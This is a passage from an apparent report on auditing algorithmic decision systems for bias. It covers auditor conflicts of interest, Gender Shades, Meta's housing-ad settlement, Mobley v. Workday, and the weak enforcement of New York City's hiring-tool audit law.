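Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but they believe every market for outside audits has the same conflict of interest. A firm that audits hiring tools has a reason to please its clients. A city could collect a fixed fee from every employer that used such a tool, assign the auditors, and have someone repeat one audit in five. An auditor who softened ten reports would then have an 89% chance of at least one being rechecked.

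The clustering in Gujarat also suggests an inexpensive test for regulators. If the law required an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and an unusual number of reports gave ratios between 0.80 and 0.82, the regulator would have reason to recheck them. The pattern alone would not prove that the auditors had lied, because employers might have adjusted their cut-offs to pass narrowly.

Rechecking may be harder for bias than for pollution. Gujarat's auditors and the people who checked them used the same equipment and procedures, and the law set a limit for each pollutant. Two honest auditors of a hiring tool can get different impact ratios if they follow different rules for counting repeat applications. A bonus for accuracy would make sense only after somebody had set such rules. Unlike a factory's emissions, hiring records can stay the same between the audit and the recheck. But if the employer had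 removed some rejected women from the records, both auditors would get the same wrong answer.

Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were working in the two regions. In 2022, Rumman Chowdhury of Twitter estimated that only 10 to 20 reputable firms were auditing algorithms, according to Goodman and Trehu. Those firms would need longer assignments than a factory inspector does. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in fields where learning a client's business takes a long time.

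The biggest difference may be the penalty a company faces for a bad result. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the factories in the sample. An employer that expects no penalty has much less reason to correct a biased tool, even if its auditor is honest.

### The case for outsiders

Journalists and researchers who audit a company without its permission don't depend on it for their next contract. They can also investigate questions that official auditors have neglected. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition software for years without comparing its accuracy across demographic groups. After an outside audit called *Gender Shades* exposed large gaps between groups in the accuracy of face analysis software, the institute found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian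 and African American people than White men.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues argue that internal audits tend to reflect the concerns of customers and regulators. A company that makes software for the police will listen to police officers, although residents of the areas they patrol may have different worries. Outside auditors can represent those residents, but they face the limited access and legal threats described earlier. Academics may also prefer new problems to important ones, and no outside auditor has a duty to return the following year to check whether a tool has improved.

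The paper's proposals are meant to give outsiders some of the support that auditors have in other fields. One is a national system for reporting incidents, similar to those for side effects of medicines. Regulators could use the reports to decide what to audit. This has worked reasonably well for nursing homes, where complaints predicted the results of later inspections. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about some problems, such as the state of their streets, so whoever runs the system would need to seek out their reports.

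Incident reports are likely to work less well for bias in hiring. A nursing home resident can see that a room is dirty, but a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether a tool is biased. Reports from employees or groups that have collected many cases would be more informative. A regulator should probably also choose some systems for audit at random, so that a tool isn't missed just because nobody has noticed its effects.

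Raji and colleagues also propose an oversight board like the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron collapsed. It could vet auditors, decide how much access they should have and discipline those who break the rules. It could also require rotation or ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they examine. The board or a central fund could pay the auditors, as in Gujarat.

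They would let academics, public interest groups, law firms and journalists become accredited auditors. They prefer accreditation by a professional body to a government licence because licences reduce the number of people who can do the work, and studies of accountants and dentists found that stricter licensing did not improve quality. Accredited auditors could get legal protection in return for following professional standards, and might lose their accreditation if they sold a company's secrets to a competitor or were careless with personal data.

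This is a sensible exchange for auditors who need confidential records, but if accreditation were compulsory, a board that came to share the industry's views could exclude the industry's harshest critics. People who only want to test a public website should be able to do so without joining the scheme.

### State inspectors

A state inspector can demand records without relying on the company's goodwill, and such an inspection can be thorough. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that government agencies were using and found that only three met its standards. According to Goodman and Trehu, at least two auditors examined each algorithm through documents, interviews and observation. They considered who was responsible for it, the quality of its data and model, privacy, computer security and ethics, and let the agency supply more evidence before reaching a final view.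 The court had published its criteria in advance, so the agencies could not choose an easier standard.

A private company might resist more than a government agency would. Regulators may also lack the staff to inspect many systems. A 2022 US bill that would have required companies to assess their algorithms included 75 new positions at the Federal Trade Commission. To assess medical devices that use AI, the Food and Drug Administration has relied largely on limited data from the manufacturers. A regulator could instead assign private auditors and have its own staff recheck a sample of their work.

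### Accreditation, standards and liability by late 2026

Accreditation can show that auditors know how to do the work, but Gujarat's experience suggests they also need a reason to do it honestly. Before the experiment, the state already required each audit team to have qualified members and to renew its certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for false reports. Even with these rules, nearly a third of the auditors' readings were false.

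Algorithm auditing still seems to lack a general system of credentials. Bramwell (2026) complains in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that an Illinois AI safety law requires an audit by members of a profession that does not exist. The Transparency Coalition is more hopeful in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, and expects auditors to operate like accounting firms. Both pieces discuss audits of AI model developers rather than of the employers and welfare offices that use decision systems, so these audits may have little to do with bias.

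At the national level, auditors have asked for rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under a White House accord on AI. Another auditor's commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers have a commercial interest, since strict rules could keep out cheaper competitors. But their concern is reasonable, given that factories in Gujarat could buy audits for less than it cost to do them properly.

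Some firms can already be accredited for a related service. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reports that Aprio was accredited to certify organisations against an international standard for AI governance. Such a certificate describes how an organisation manages its AI. The supermarket chain could have good procedures and still use a tool that passes far fewer women than men.

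Governments are still considering broader schemes. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) discusses ways to support a high-quality assurance market, but the government that published it has since left office. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers proposals from US legislators, the executive branch and industry. The center's companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

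Liability is another way to discourage careless work. Financial auditors may have to answer to regulators and third parties if they miss false statements in a company's accounts or knowingly help with fraud. Goodman and Trehu warn that the same threat could make algorithm auditors uselessly cautious unless they know what standard applies. Proving that an auditor had been negligent would also be difficult if nobody had agreed how to count applicants or which gap mattered.

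Financial auditing took a long time to develop such standards. English law required company audits in the mid-19th century, before auditing was an organised profession. The United States required audited accounts from public companies only after the stock market crash of 1929, and created a board to oversee auditors in 2002. A law on algorithm audits could start with a narrower duty, making auditors liable for false statements about what they examined, who paid them and what the company refused to show them. A court could judge such statements without first deciding what counts as fair.

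## What happens after an audit finds bias

Suppose an auditor with no reason to please the vendor reports that the supermarket chain's hiring tool passes 52% of men and 36% of women, and that the 20 points for unbroken employment cause the gap. The chain can read the report and carry on using the tool. Getting from the finding to a remedy can take up to nine steps:

1. *Notice.* The auditor sends the finding to the chain and the vendor.
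2. *Reply.* By a set date, they justify the 20 points, dispute the figures or admit the fault.
3. *Publication.* The auditor publishes the finding together with the reply.
4. *Correction.* The vendor removes the points, or the chain changes its cut-off.
5. *Repeat test.* The auditor measures the pass rates again.
6. *Suspension.* The chain stops using the tool until it passes.
7. *Withdrawal.* The chain abandons the tool, or the vendor stops selling it.
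8. *Compensation.* The companies pay the people they wrongly rejected or reconsider their applications.
9. *Fine.* A regulator or court penalises the companies, as New York City's law on hiring tools allows.

Few cases include all nine, and the order can change. If a tool is cutting off people's benefits, the welfare office should suspend it before disputing the figures. An outside auditor can give notice, publish the finding, and repeat the test if the product is publicly available. Suspension, compensation and fines require the company's agreement or someone with legal power over the company, which is why Kun includes sanctions in the definition of accountability.

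Correcting the tool helps only people who apply afterwards. In the example, 880 of the 2,000 applicants passed. If the chain dropped the 20 points and lowered the cut-off until 880 passed again, 440 men and 440 women would get through. If long gaps are equally common at every score from 50 to 69, about 144 women and 48 men whom the tool had rejected would now pass. The chain could identify them by rescoring its old applications. Deciding what it owes them is harder, because they lost only a chance of an interview and many would not have got the job.

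### Naming companies in *Gender Shades*

The best-known evidence that publishing an audit can lead to correction comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed from a photograph whether someone was male or female. About 80% or more of the people in existing sets of test photographs had lighter skin, so the researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves.

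In April and May 2017, the three products classified between 88% and 94% of the faces correctly. But they misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Poor photographs did not fully explain the gap. In the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality, Microsoft's product misclassified only darker-skinned women.

The researchers sent the companies the paper, with company names removed, on 19 December 2017, giving them time to respond before *The New York Times* reported the results in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, and the other two companies took a little over six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named.

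| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Errors for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors for lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

Microsoft's mistakes on the benchmark's roughly 270 darker-skinned women fell from about 56 to 4. Chance can't explain a drop that large, but it is harder to say how much of it the audit caused. Nobody randomly chose which companies to name, and there were no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos, so both might have started out worse and improved just as quickly. Face analysis was also advancing at the time, and the three named companies might have updated their products anyway.

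Some signs suggest that the audit mattered. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and all three companies improved most for the group on which they had done worst. But they may have improved mainly on this type of photograph. The auditors had not given them the benchmark, but anyone could have rebuilt it from the information in the paper.

IBM's own retest shows why the auditor should do the repeat test. The company reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate the auditors found, because it counted only cases in which its software was at least 99% confident.

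To make its software work for more people, IBM assembled a large collection of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr without the consent of the people photographed. A better score at guessing gender was also little evidence of performance at *face recognition*, the separate task of matching a face to an identity, in which later government tests found large racial gaps.

These products have since changed or disappeared, so the error rates no longer describe current products. In June 2020, during protests in the United States against racism and police violence, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused sales to the police, initially for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to them until Congress had passed a law on the technology. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed gender. Campaigners and politicians had cited *Gender Shades* in their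 demands for restrictions, but the 2020 decisions cannot be credited to the audit alone because they came during the protests.

### Which audits lead to action

Most audits have no such visible results. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022. They also examined audits by journalists, civil society groups, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies. For each kind of auditor, they looked for documented effects such as a changed algorithm, a new policy or a fine, and concluded that only some audits produced the intended accountability.

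Academic audits often had no clear effect. Among studies that tested a product, model or algorithm, about a third mentioned bias in the abstract, but only 14% mentioned accountability there. Researchers seldom demanded a specific change. Many of the prominent studies had co-authors who worked at large technology companies and usually examined their own employers' systems. The academic audits that led to the most observable changes tended to name the company publicly, and news outlets, activists and regulators then took up the results.

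Audits by journalists sometimes led to regulatory action or lawsuits, and civil society groups won court cases and moratoriums. Foxglove, a non-profit law firm in Britain, starts from a specific complaint and works with the people affected. Birhane and colleagues credit its work with helping to reverse the algorithm that set English school-leavers' A-level grades in 2020 and to halt one that sorted visa applications. Luminos.Law, a commercial firm that audits AI for its clients, markets its work as "privileged and confidential", so outsiders can't tell what those clients changed.

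Each successful example has an identified organisation, a specific harm, a demand and somebody able to press it. But the study can't show how much each of these raises the chance of success. Its examples from outside universities are mostly well-known organisations, and it counted effects generously, including press coverage. A company that quietly fixed a fault after a confidential audit would not appear as a success.

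### How organisations respond to complaints

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) followed disputes from the complaint onwards. They found 87 candidate cases by searching news reports, a database of AI incidents and two earlier collections of cases. They kept 43 in which identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new patterns. One researcher coded every case for who complained, what they complained about, how the organisation responded and what resulted. Two others each recoded half. They disagreed with the original coding in 12 cases, mostly because they had found more evidence, and settled these by discussion.

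Organisations usually resisted, in six ways.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions |
| Denying or playing down the harm | Arkansas officials stressed that some disabled people had gained hours of home care, although nearly half had lost a substantial number |
| Restricting who can complain, or where | Clearview AI said an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York |
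| Defending the system | Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called the A-level results "robust" and "dependable" |
| Withholding information | Idaho said the formula it used to set disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret |
| Conceding a little, or delaying | Amazon appealed against a fine and continued the disputed practice in the meantime |

Some of these responses are legitimate. A company may be right that it caused no harm, and anyone may appeal against a fine. Pi and colleagues point out that even a defence that eventually fails takes time and money from the people complaining, who can usually spare less of both than the organisation can.

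The Idaho case shows how long this can take. When Idaho refused to reveal its formula, the people whose care had been cut stopped trying to prove the formula wrong and argued instead that the state had violated their right to due process by giving them no real opportunity to challenge the cuts. In 2017 they secured a commitment to replace the system, but the state had still not finished by 2026, about 14 years after the dispute began.

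In contrast, the British government withdrew the A-level algorithm within days of the results, and Stanford University quickly dropped an algorithm that had put almost none of its junior doctors in the first group for Covid-19 vaccines. In both cases, the harm was obvious, and one institution was clearly responsible and had an easy alternative. The government, for example, could give A-level students the grades their teachers had predicted.

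A biased hiring tool usually has only the last of these advantages. The supermarket chain could drop the 20 points in an afternoon. But its rejected applicants don't know one another and can't see the pattern, and the chain and the vendor can each blame the other. An audit can supply evidence of the harm. If it also shows who chose the scoring rule and the cut-off, responsibility is harder to deny.

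Remedies for individuals and changes to a system often came separately. Arkansas gave some people back pay while resisting an audit of its algorithm. Character.AI, a chatbot company, restricted children's use of its service before any of the families suing it had won anything. Abandoned systems sometimes reappeared elsewhere. Pi and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to treat the implementation of a decision as a separate stage, with its own monitoring.

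These patterns are useful as hypotheses, but the researchers drew them from the same 43 disputes the patterns are meant to explain. Many of those disputes were about matters other than bias, such as copyright or the construction of data centres. The method also favoured disputes that reached the press or the courts, so the study can't show how often an organisation fixes a bias problem after a private complaint.

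### A numerical target for Meta's housing ads

A regulator can turn a finding into a binding target with a deadline. In 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta, which owns Facebook, of violating the Fair Housing Act. Advertisers choose a broad audience for an ad, and Meta's software then selects which people in that audience see it. The department alleged that this selection depended partly on characteristics such as race and sex. To settle the case, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the act but a trivial sum for Meta. It also withdrew a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed to change how it delivered housing ads.

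The new system compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 58% of the views, the difference is 8 percentage points. The settlement calls this difference the *variance*, which is not what statisticians mean by the word. In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets for most housing ads, which Meta had to meet by the end of that year. The variance had to be 10% or less for sex in 91.7% of these ads, and for estimated race or ethnicity in 81.0% of them. The consulting firm Guidehouse served as an "independent third-party reviewer", a phrase Birhane and colleagues quote.

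An outsider can check such a target far more easily than a promise to treat everyone fairly, but this one has gaps. Almost a fifth of the ads could exceed the limit for race, by any amount. The target also limits only the difference between groups. Suppose 700 men and 300 women from an evenly divided audience would see an ad for a flat. Meta could remove the difference by withholding the ad from 400 of the men, without showing it to any more women.

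Basileal Imana and colleagues made this criticism in a 2025 evaluation. They also objected that the settlement counts views, so one person who sees an ad five times counts as much as five people who see it once. When they tested the system with real ads, it reduced the variance, but advertisers paid more for each person they reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. A reviewer of such a settlement should therefore check how many people in each group an ad reaches, as well as whether the company has met the agreed number.

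### Suing the vendor in *Mobley v. Workday*

If no regulator acts, the people affected can go to court. The leading American case on hiring software began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose products more than 11,500 organisations use. Mobley alleged that its screening tools discriminated against applicants who were Black, over 40 or disabled. Workday's software compares applicants' skills with the job, assesses how well an application matches a vacancy, and suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday denies that its technology discriminates. After an early ruling for Mobley, a Workday spokesperson said the decision relied "on allegations, not evidence", according to KEYT, a Californian television station.

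Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 the court let the case proceed, holding that Mobley had adequately alleged that Workday acted as its customers' agent, which would make it an employer under federal discrimination law (Bloomberg Government, *Workday Loses Bid to Toss Bias Claims Over AI Hiring Tools*, 2024). In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under Californian law. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood of Duane Morris, a law firm that advises employers, report her reasoning that a vendor can be directly liable under that law for its own part in screening applicants, whether or not its customers are liable. If other courts agree, vendors will find it much harder to pass all the blame to the companies that use their tools.

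The age claim has advanced furthest. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over sue as a *collective*, which each member chooses to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley only had to meet a low standard at that stage. Workday then argued that job applicants cannot sue over disparate impact under the law against age discrimination. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, HR Dive reports, and in July she refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

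The plaintiffs have continued without the federal support they had early in the case. The EEOC backed Mobley then and cited its guidance on algorithms, which it later deleted. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* discusses the case in the context of President Trump's April 2025 order telling federal agencies to move away from disparate impact. The order does not prevent private lawsuits, but private plaintiffs can't demand records as easily as a regulator can.

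Getting evidence has been difficult. Workday tests its tools for bias and says so in a public fact sheet, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that it did not have to hand over the test data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice, and mentioning the tests in public did not waive that privilege. The ruling lets a vendor advertise that it tests for bias while keeping the results secret. Maatman and colleagues therefore advise companies to have lawyers direct such tests.

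The judge also decided that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant records, because it had no legal right to demand them from those customers. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Workday did have to hand over reports on the make-up of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools in its own hiring and the reports might show whether it knew of any disparities.

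Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two documents that Workday filed on 10 November. The first is a motion asking Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Members have to show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it. The second is a brief opposing the plaintiffs' motion to represent everyone affected by the alleged race, sex, age and disability discrimination, potentially millions of people.

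Some of Workday's arguments have merit. Its customers choose which features to switch on and how to configure them, so a disparity at one employer may not exist at another. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applications fail at any employer. Testing whether the features made a difference would require comparing older and younger applicants' success rates at both sets of employers, but the data do not include applicants' ages.

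Lin is due to hear the plaintiffs' motion and Workday's on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. If Lin breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their age claims individually.

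## New York City's bias audit law in practice

The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* have struggled to get figures showing how hiring software treats different groups. New York City's Local Law 144 requires some employers to publish such figures every year. The city enacted the law in late 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software.

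### What an employer has to do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people, if it "substantially assists or replaces" an employer's own judgement in hiring or promotion. The job must be at an office in the city or be a remote job attached to one. Suppose that the supermarket chain uses its hiring tool for an office in New York. Guidance from the agency that enforces the law, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), gives the chain three duties:

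- *Audit.* An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. At a minimum, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women.
- *Publication.* The chain must post a summary of the results on its website. The summary gives the impact ratios, the number of applicants in each category, the number whose category is unknown, the source of the data and the date when the chain began using the tool.
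- *Notice.* The chain must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool, at least 10 business days beforehand, and say which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

The notice can be a general statement on the chain's careers page. Once it has been there for 10 business days, the chain can use the tool for any later vacancy. The notice must explain how to request an adjustment that other laws require, for example because of a disability. Other applicants have no right to ask for a person to assess them instead.

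An auditor doesn't count as independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. But the city doesn't approve auditors, and the company that needs the audit can choose its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

An employer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one vacancy or one applicant. At one violation a day, the maximum would be $547,500 a year. Applicants can't sue under the law.

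A bad result carries no penalty, because the law has no pass mark. If the tool's impact ratio for women were 0.3, the chain could publish the figure and keep using it. The chain would still have to obey discrimination law, but those complaints go to a different body, the city's Commission on Human Rights. Local Law 144 therefore relies on other people to act on the published figures. Applicants might avoid an employer with poor results, or a regulator might investigate it, and vendors would then have a reason to make fairer tools.

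### How the rules narrowed the law

The law left the department to decide how much a tool must influence a decision for the law to cover it. CIO Dive reports that the department proposed rules in September 2022, revised them that December after a public hearing, and changed them again after a second hearing in January. The department published the final version in April 2023.

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) studied the public comments on these drafts. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of the findings, industry lobbying influenced the definition of a covered tool and helped keep the audits focused on race and sex, leaving out age, disability and pregnancy. An audit under the law would therefore not test for the age discrimination that Workday's critics allege.

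Under the final rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The chain's tool qualifies because recruiters never open an application that scores below 70. If they read every application and gave the score the same weight as experience, the chain could use the same software and scores without an audit. The chain decides for itself whether its tool qualifies, and nobody has a formal way under the law to challenge that decision.

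The department's guidance also exempts software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. Jobindex's recommender, which listed women less often than men, would probably not need an audit in New York.

Even for a covered tool, the required figures may not reflect the employer's actual decisions. If a tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, whatever cut-off the employer uses. In an earlier example, men's scores averaged 60 and women's 57.5, with a standard deviation of 10. If equal numbers of men and women apply, the median is 58.75. About 55% of men and 45% of women score above it, so the published impact ratio would be 0.82, compared with 0.67 at the chain's actual cut-off of 70.

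Cen and Alur note that the rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The chain in the earlier example, which had an impact ratio of 0.90 at each of three stages and 0.73 overall, could therefore comply by publishing the 0.90.

Groves and colleagues also interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, who described difficulty getting the data they needed. Some worried that loose rules would let employers choose favorable data or comply in a way that defeated the law's purpose. *Auditing Work* concludes that the law has failed to create an effective auditing regime.

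### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central list, so the six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as a single audit.

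Researchers found bias audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how many companies broke the law.

Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio that fell below the four-fifths threshold. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex.

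This doesn't mean that 53% of the tools were biased, because one audit can include 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for their combinations), and a small group can easily have a low ratio by chance. Wright and colleagues examined 13 different reports from the law's first months and found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. If low ratios were that rare and occurred at random, an audit with 23 ratios would still have a 42% chance of including at least one. The two studies' findings are therefore closer than they appear from the headline figures.

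The source of the data is a bigger problem. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used *test data*, meaning any data that doesn't come from an employer's use of the tool. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the other 9% used. The department allows test data if there are too few real records, and has set no requirements for it.

Some auditors used a random number function to generate scores for fake applicants. Random scores give every group the same chance of scoring above the median, so large groups will have impact ratios close to 1 however biased the real tool is. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

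Real records may also reveal little about a particular employer. Auditors may pool data from several companies that use the same tool, even for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. They also found identical results in reports from different employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all used tools from HireVue, and their reports appeared to include some of the same calculations. The rules permit this, but readers could easily mistake the shared calculations for separate analyses of each employer.

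Many reports left out basic facts. The law requires employers to state when they began using a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find this date in 86% of the audits. In 62% they couldn't identify the job. They also found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using their tools and so no longer needed an audit. Others overwrote the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy.

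Companies made broad claims despite these weaknesses, which is the risk of audit-washing described earlier. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The published version did not appear to include the number of applicants in each group or indicate whether any applicants' group was unknown. An auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when race or sex data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

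### How much missing data can change a result

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. In several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires a summary to state how many such applicants there were, but leaves them out of the impact ratios.

Suppose that 100 women, 100 men and 50 people of unknown sex apply for a job, and that 40 of the women and 50 of the men advance. An auditor who ignores the other 50 reports an impact ratio for women of 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far such a ratio could be from the truth by assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, and that either none or all of them advanced:

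- lowest selection rate = known members selected ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)
- highest selection rate = (known members selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

If all 50 unknown applicants are women, the women's selection rate lies between 40 ÷ 150 = 27% and 90 ÷ 150 = 60%. Dividing by the men's rate of 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. A milder assumption is that the unknown applicants have the same mix of men and women as the others, so 25 of them are women. The table shows the results under both assumptions, with the men's rate held at 50%.

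| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Women who advance | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| All women, none advance | 40 of 150 | 0.53 |
| All women, all advance | 90 of 150 | 1.20 |
| 25 women, none of them advance | 40 of 125 | 0.64 |
| 25 women, all of them advance | 65 of 125 | 1.04 |

The ratio could fall outside even the wider range, because the men's rate could change too. If the unknown applicants were 25 women who all advanced and 25 men who all failed, the ratio would be 0.52 ÷ 0.40 = 1.3.

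Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits that gave the number of unknown applicants. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, and 28% under the milder one, which still allows every unknown member of a group to fail. Many apparently good results are therefore uncertain, although these percentages don't show how many ratios were really below 0.8.

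The city's rules make gaps in demographic data hard to fill, because auditors can't infer applicants' sex or race from other information, such as their names. This avoids the errors that inference introduces, but an employer that doesn't ask applicants about their sex or race can use test data instead. The employers that know least about how their hiring tools affect real applicants may therefore find it easiest to present their audits as reassuring.

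Gerchick and colleagues recommend also publishing the selection rate of applicants whose demographics are unknown. If 22 of the 50 had advanced, for example, readers could rule out the two cases in which all 50 had the same result. But the women's ratio would still be 0.53 if those 22 were all men and the 28 who failed were all women. Better data collection would reduce this uncertainty more than publishing the rate would.

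### Why silence is hard to interpret

An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations, some lawful and some not. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have completed an audit but decided not to publish it, or put the documents where few people would find them. It may have sent its notices by email or post. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*, meaning that the public can count only the employers that comply.

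They reached this conclusion after 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its pages on job sites, and often gave up after clicking through well over a dozen pages. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

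The 18 reports do not mean that only 5% of employers complied, because many may not have needed an audit, and 124 employers had no vacancy in the city at the time. The students did not submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse work.

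Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders could not check whether they were right. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Others posted notices saying that they did not rely solely on such tools, which is not enough to exempt them.

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results, since a lawsuit based on them may cost far more than the city's penalties. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. In the auditors' experience, many and perhaps most tools on the market violated the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 published ratios were low, which is hard to explain unless employers mostly publish the good audits.

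Wright and colleagues know of one employer that removed a report showing impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York. The researchers can't prove that employers are hiding bad results, but readers can't assume that the published audits are a fair sample of the tools in use.

### The state's audit of enforcement

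The city's department could demand information that students can't, but it seldom did. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. This audit was separate from the comptroller's reviews of city agencies' own use of AI. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary for businesses by the law firm DLA Piper.

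The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. Timko and Schmidt say in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits under the law and could gain from stricter enforcement.

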